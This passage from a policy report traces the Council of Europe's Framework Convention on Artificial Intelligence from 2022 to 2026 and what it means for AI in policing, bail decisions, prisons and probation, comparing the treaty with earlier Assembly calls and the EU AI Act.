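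| Answer to the specific request | Refers to the Hamburg decisions | Shares the concern, with no undertaking | Will "bear in mind" the request in future work |

The passage on a binding instrument was thus standard text. It directly answered only Recommendation 2181, in which the Assembly had asked for such an instrument, and the reply to that recommendation consists largely of the quotation from Hamburg. The parts of the ministers' reply specific to policing were the agreement on risk, the three named rights, the references to existing standards and the remark about patchworks.

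In their reply on discrimination, the ministers promised to bear in mind the "particularly serious potential impact" of AI on equality. They made no such promise about policing, although they agreed that the impact there could be particularly serious. This difference is harder to explain, because the Assembly had made nearly the same request in both cases. The omission may be an accident of drafting. Such a promise would have committed the ministers to little, but the Assembly could have cited it once the treaty negotiations began.

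## The Framework Convention and criminal justice, 2022 to 2026

The work the foreign ministers started in Hamburg led to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. It covers ordinary policing and the courts, but mostly through general rules that leave states a wide choice of measures. It was still not in force by late 2026.

### From CAHAI's last paper to the treaty

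CAHAI adopted its final paper, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2022), in early December 2021, six weeks after the ministers replied to Recommendation 2182. CAHAI recommended that the rules for public bodies in a general treaty should focus on law enforcement, the administration of justice and public administration. Fields such as health care and education could have separate instruments. The ministers had not given policing this priority in their reply.

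CAHAI also repeated two ideas from its feasibility study, possible bans and a right to human review. It extended the right to any public decision that an AI system had taken or informed, unless an overriding interest excluded review, and proposed requiring authorities to tell people what part the system had played. CAHAI left the question of national security open and suggested public registers of government AI only for a possible additional instrument.

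CAHAI's successor, the CAI, held ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. In June 2022, the ministers' deputies instructed it to concentrate on "general common principles", according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the talks, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Civil society groups could observe the plenary meetings but not the drafting group, and Fair Trials was among those that objected.

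The Assembly's own representative could not attend the drafting group either. Ævarsdóttir (2024), an Icelandic member and the rapporteur for the Assembly's opinion on the draft, reported in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* that the group settled the treaty's scope at the very end, which left the plenary no time for meaningful debate.

The Assembly adopted that opinion on 18 April 2024 by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. It welcomed the draft in *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) but proposed eleven amendments. Several would have helped suspects, including ones that added references to human review and judicial review, narrowed the exception for national security, and listed powers for oversight bodies. The Assembly also expected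 further instruments for specific sectors, and Ævarsdóttir named law enforcement and justice among those sectors.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024 without any of the eleven amendments. A footnote in the accompanying explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists Resolution 2342 and Recommendation 2182, along with the other AI texts of October 2020, among the documents that the negotiators took into account.

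### Which systems the treaty covers

Article 3 of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) has separate rules for public and private actors. Each Party (a state or the European Union, once bound by the treaty) must apply the Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The explanatory report extends this to procurement and to companies under contract with an authority, so a police force could not avoid the treaty by buying its forecasts from a company like PredPol.

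For other private activities, a Party must address the risks but may choose how. It can apply the treaty's main obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, and it must declare its choice. This choice affects suspects mainly when police use products that a company made for other customers. For example, the public-sector rule would have covered Durham's use of Experian's marketing profiles in HART, but it might not have covered Experian's work in compiling them.

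A Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers the prevention, investigation and prosecution of crime, even when public security is threatened, as long as national security is not at stake. Counter-terrorism is harder to classify, and the treaty leaves that judgement largely to the state concerned. If an intelligence service and a police force share a facial recognition system, the treaty would still cover its use against ordinary crime.

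Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The treaty would therefore probably cover a trial that directs officers to real streets or rates real suspects. This partly addresses the Assembly's concern about ethics shopping, because a company could not avoid the treaty by running such trials with a police force in another Party.

### The principles and the rights of defendants

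The Convention obliges Parties to apply existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones. It requires them to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state that considers its present law sufficient can leave that law unchanged. The explanatory report also allows Parties to take account of the "specificities" of law enforcement and the judiciary. A government could use this wording to justify stricter or looser safeguards.

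The main principles, in Articles 7 to 12, are dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, and reliability. They largely match the five principles in Resolution 2342. Parties undertake to work against existing inequalities as well as to prevent discrimination. The explanatory report mentions biased training data and people who trust a machine's output without question, two of the concerns in the Assembly's 2018 motion.

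On transparency, the drafters described explanations as "particularly crucial" in criminal justice and a few other fields. An explanation could list the factors that a system uses. But the drafters made explanations subject to technical feasibility, and states may weigh disclosure against trade secrets and national security.

Articles 14 and 15 matter most to a defendant. Where a system may significantly affect human rights, a Party must ensure that relevant information about it is documented and given to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected. The information must be enough for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". They must also have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities, and effective procedural safeguards under existing law.

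These duties depend on two thresholds, "significantly" and "substantially", which each Party interprets for itself within human rights law. The articles do not mention human review. The explanatory report says that effective safeguards should include it, but the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. A defendant could cite the report, though a court would not have to follow it.

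Article 16 requires Parties to have measures for assessing and reducing risks throughout a system's life, with documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. A Party must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. Each Party decides which uses those are and whether to ban them, so a government that considers predictive policing compatible with human rights need not prohibit it.

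Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one independent and impartial body with the powers, expertise and resources needed to oversee compliance. The body may sit within government if it is independent enough in its work. A purely advisory committee like the one in the West Midlands would probably need more powers to qualify.

### A bail refusal under the treaty

Suppose the Convention is in force and a court in one of its Parties refuses bail to a man accused of burglary. The judge has seen a score from a commercial program that rates the man as likely to reoffend.

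The treaty applies because the court is a public authority and the case does not involve national security. Detention directly affects the right to liberty, so the man should also meet the first threshold. The second is more difficult because it depends on the reasons the judge gives. If she writes that she relied on the score, it substantially informed her decision. If she writes that two missed court dates were reason enough, the state could treat the score as incidental, and the man could lose his claim to the information he needs to contest it. He may have no way of showing how much the score influenced her.

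If he meets both thresholds, he should receive enough information to challenge the decision. A list of factors might help him show that the program counted another man's conviction as his, but it would not show whether the program wrongly rates people from his district as high-risk more often than others. ProPublica needed thousands of records to find such a pattern in COMPAS. His lawyer would need error rates or test data, and the state could weigh that request against the supplier's trade secrets.

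Human review would add little here, because a judge has already made the decision and a second judge with the same unexplained score could assess it no better. The man could complain to a competent authority, which under Article 14 need not be a court. This gap is less serious in Council of Europe member states, because the European Convention on Human Rights already entitles detainees to have a court review the lawfulness of their detention. The Framework Convention has no court of its own. Its Conference of the Parties, which follows up on implementation, consists of government representatives and does not hear individual cases.

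### Comparison with the thirteen calls

The Convention matches the Assembly's calls for impact assessment and independent oversight most closely. It contains weaker versions of most of the others.

| Call in Resolution 2342 | Closest provision in the Convention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National legal framework | Art. 1: legislative, administrative or other measures | Weakened |
| Legal basis for each application and its data | Art. 11: protection of personal data; nothing specific on the application | Weakened |
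| Justification, stated purpose and proof that it works | Arts. 12 and 16: reliability, attention to intended use, testing where appropriate | Weakened |
| Public consultation | Art. 19: Parties "seek to ensure" public discussion, as appropriate | Weakened |
| In-house expertise | Art. 20: Parties encourage expert skills | Weakened |
| Policy goals not limited to what AI can do | None | Absent |
| Initial and periodic impact assessments | Art. 16: repeated assessment and monitoring | Largely met |
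| Care in adding AI to existing technology | Art. 16: testing after significant changes, where appropriate | Weakened |
| Register of public-sector applications | None; Art. 14 requires documentation only | Absent |
| Explainable decisions | Arts. 8 and 14: adequate transparency, information for contesting decisions | Weakened |
| Only systems that users can scrutinise and test on site | None | Absent |
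| Independent ethical oversight | Art. 26: independent bodies with the necessary powers | Largely met |
| Effective judicial review | Art. 14: effective remedies and complaints to competent authorities | Weakened |

Of the three missing calls, those for a register and for on-site testing would have addressed the black-box problem most directly. Both might have helped the man refused bail, if his lawyer could consult the register.

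Unlike the Assembly's calls, the treaty will bind its Parties, which is an important advantage. A modest obligation on oversight may therefore have more effect than a stronger call that governments can ignore. The Convention also goes further than the resolution by having states consider bans, which the Assembly had not asked them to do.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics of the draft objected most to the choice it gave states over private companies. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, quoted by Ævarsdóttir, saw an "important protection gap", because companies develop and deploy many AI systems. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), unclear rules for companies could also make the law less predictable.

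Defenders of the compromise can reply that every Party must still address private-sector risks and report on what it has done. Ævarsdóttir disliked the arrangement but thought it unrealistic to reopen the negotiations, and she hoped that reporting and peer pressure would lead to improvement. Some negotiating states would not accept equal rules for both sectors, so insisting on them might have left the treaty with fewer members. The gap is also narrower in criminal justice than the general criticism suggests, because contractors working for the police come under the public-sector rule.

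The national security exemption is harder to defend. A person whom a security service assesses with AI may lose what the Convention adds, such as documentation and information for contesting a decision. Exempt activities must still comply with international human rights law, which generally requires interference with rights to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, but those duties exist without the Convention. Ævarsdóttir noted that states must report their choice on private actors but not their use of this exemption. Opinio Juris, however, overstated the exemption by quoting the article as covering all "national interests", when the treaty's words are "national security interests".

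Others criticised the general wording. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU body, expected the broad and "largely declarative" provisions to produce different results in different countries. It also regretted the absence of "red lines", which Amnesty International wanted for predictive policing and facial recognition in public places. The drafters answered in the explanatory report that they had deliberately chosen general principles so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances change. That is reasonable for a treaty meant to cover every use of AI on several continents, but it works well for policing only if more detailed rules follow.

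### The recommendation on prisons and probation

On 9 October 2024, five weeks after the Convention opened for signature, the ministers adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States*, which covers AI in prisons and probation. It is not binding, but it is more specific than the Convention.

Where a decision based on AI affects human rights, there should be a procedure for human review and an effective way to complain. Authorities should use AI only if strictly necessary, and independent evaluators should check its performance regularly. On risk assessment, the ministers asked developers to deal with bias and unrepresentative data. They wanted the results used only to manage risk, and qualified professionals, not software, to make the resulting decisions.

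These rules would apply to a tool like COMPAS when a probation service uses it to plan supervision. They do not cover a police force that uses HART to decide who may avoid prosecution, or a judge who consults a score when deciding on bail. The same program could therefore be subject to specific standards after conviction but only general ones before trial, when the law still presumes the person innocent.

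### Signatures, ratification and the EU's AI Act

The Convention had 21 signatories and one ratification in late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Union, the only signatory to have ratified, did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

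Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are needed. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts once these conditions are met. Even a fifth ratification in December 2026 would not bring it into force until 1 April 2027.

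Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. No EU country has signed separately. A Council of Europe leaflet counts "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) lists Switzerland's path to ratification among the topics of an anniversary conference in Zurich in September.

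When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the main obligations to private actors through the AI Act, its general law on AI. This covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Norway has also declared that it will apply those obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", according to Overheid.nl. The Convention covers police forces directly as public authorities, regardless of these declarations.

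The AI Act has much more specific rules on policing. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity, so it might not apply to a system like HART. From the same date, the Act has also limited police use of live facial recognition in public places to a few purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. It classes many tools for assessing reoffending risk as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, human oversight and registration, although police systems go into a non-public part of the EU's register. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.
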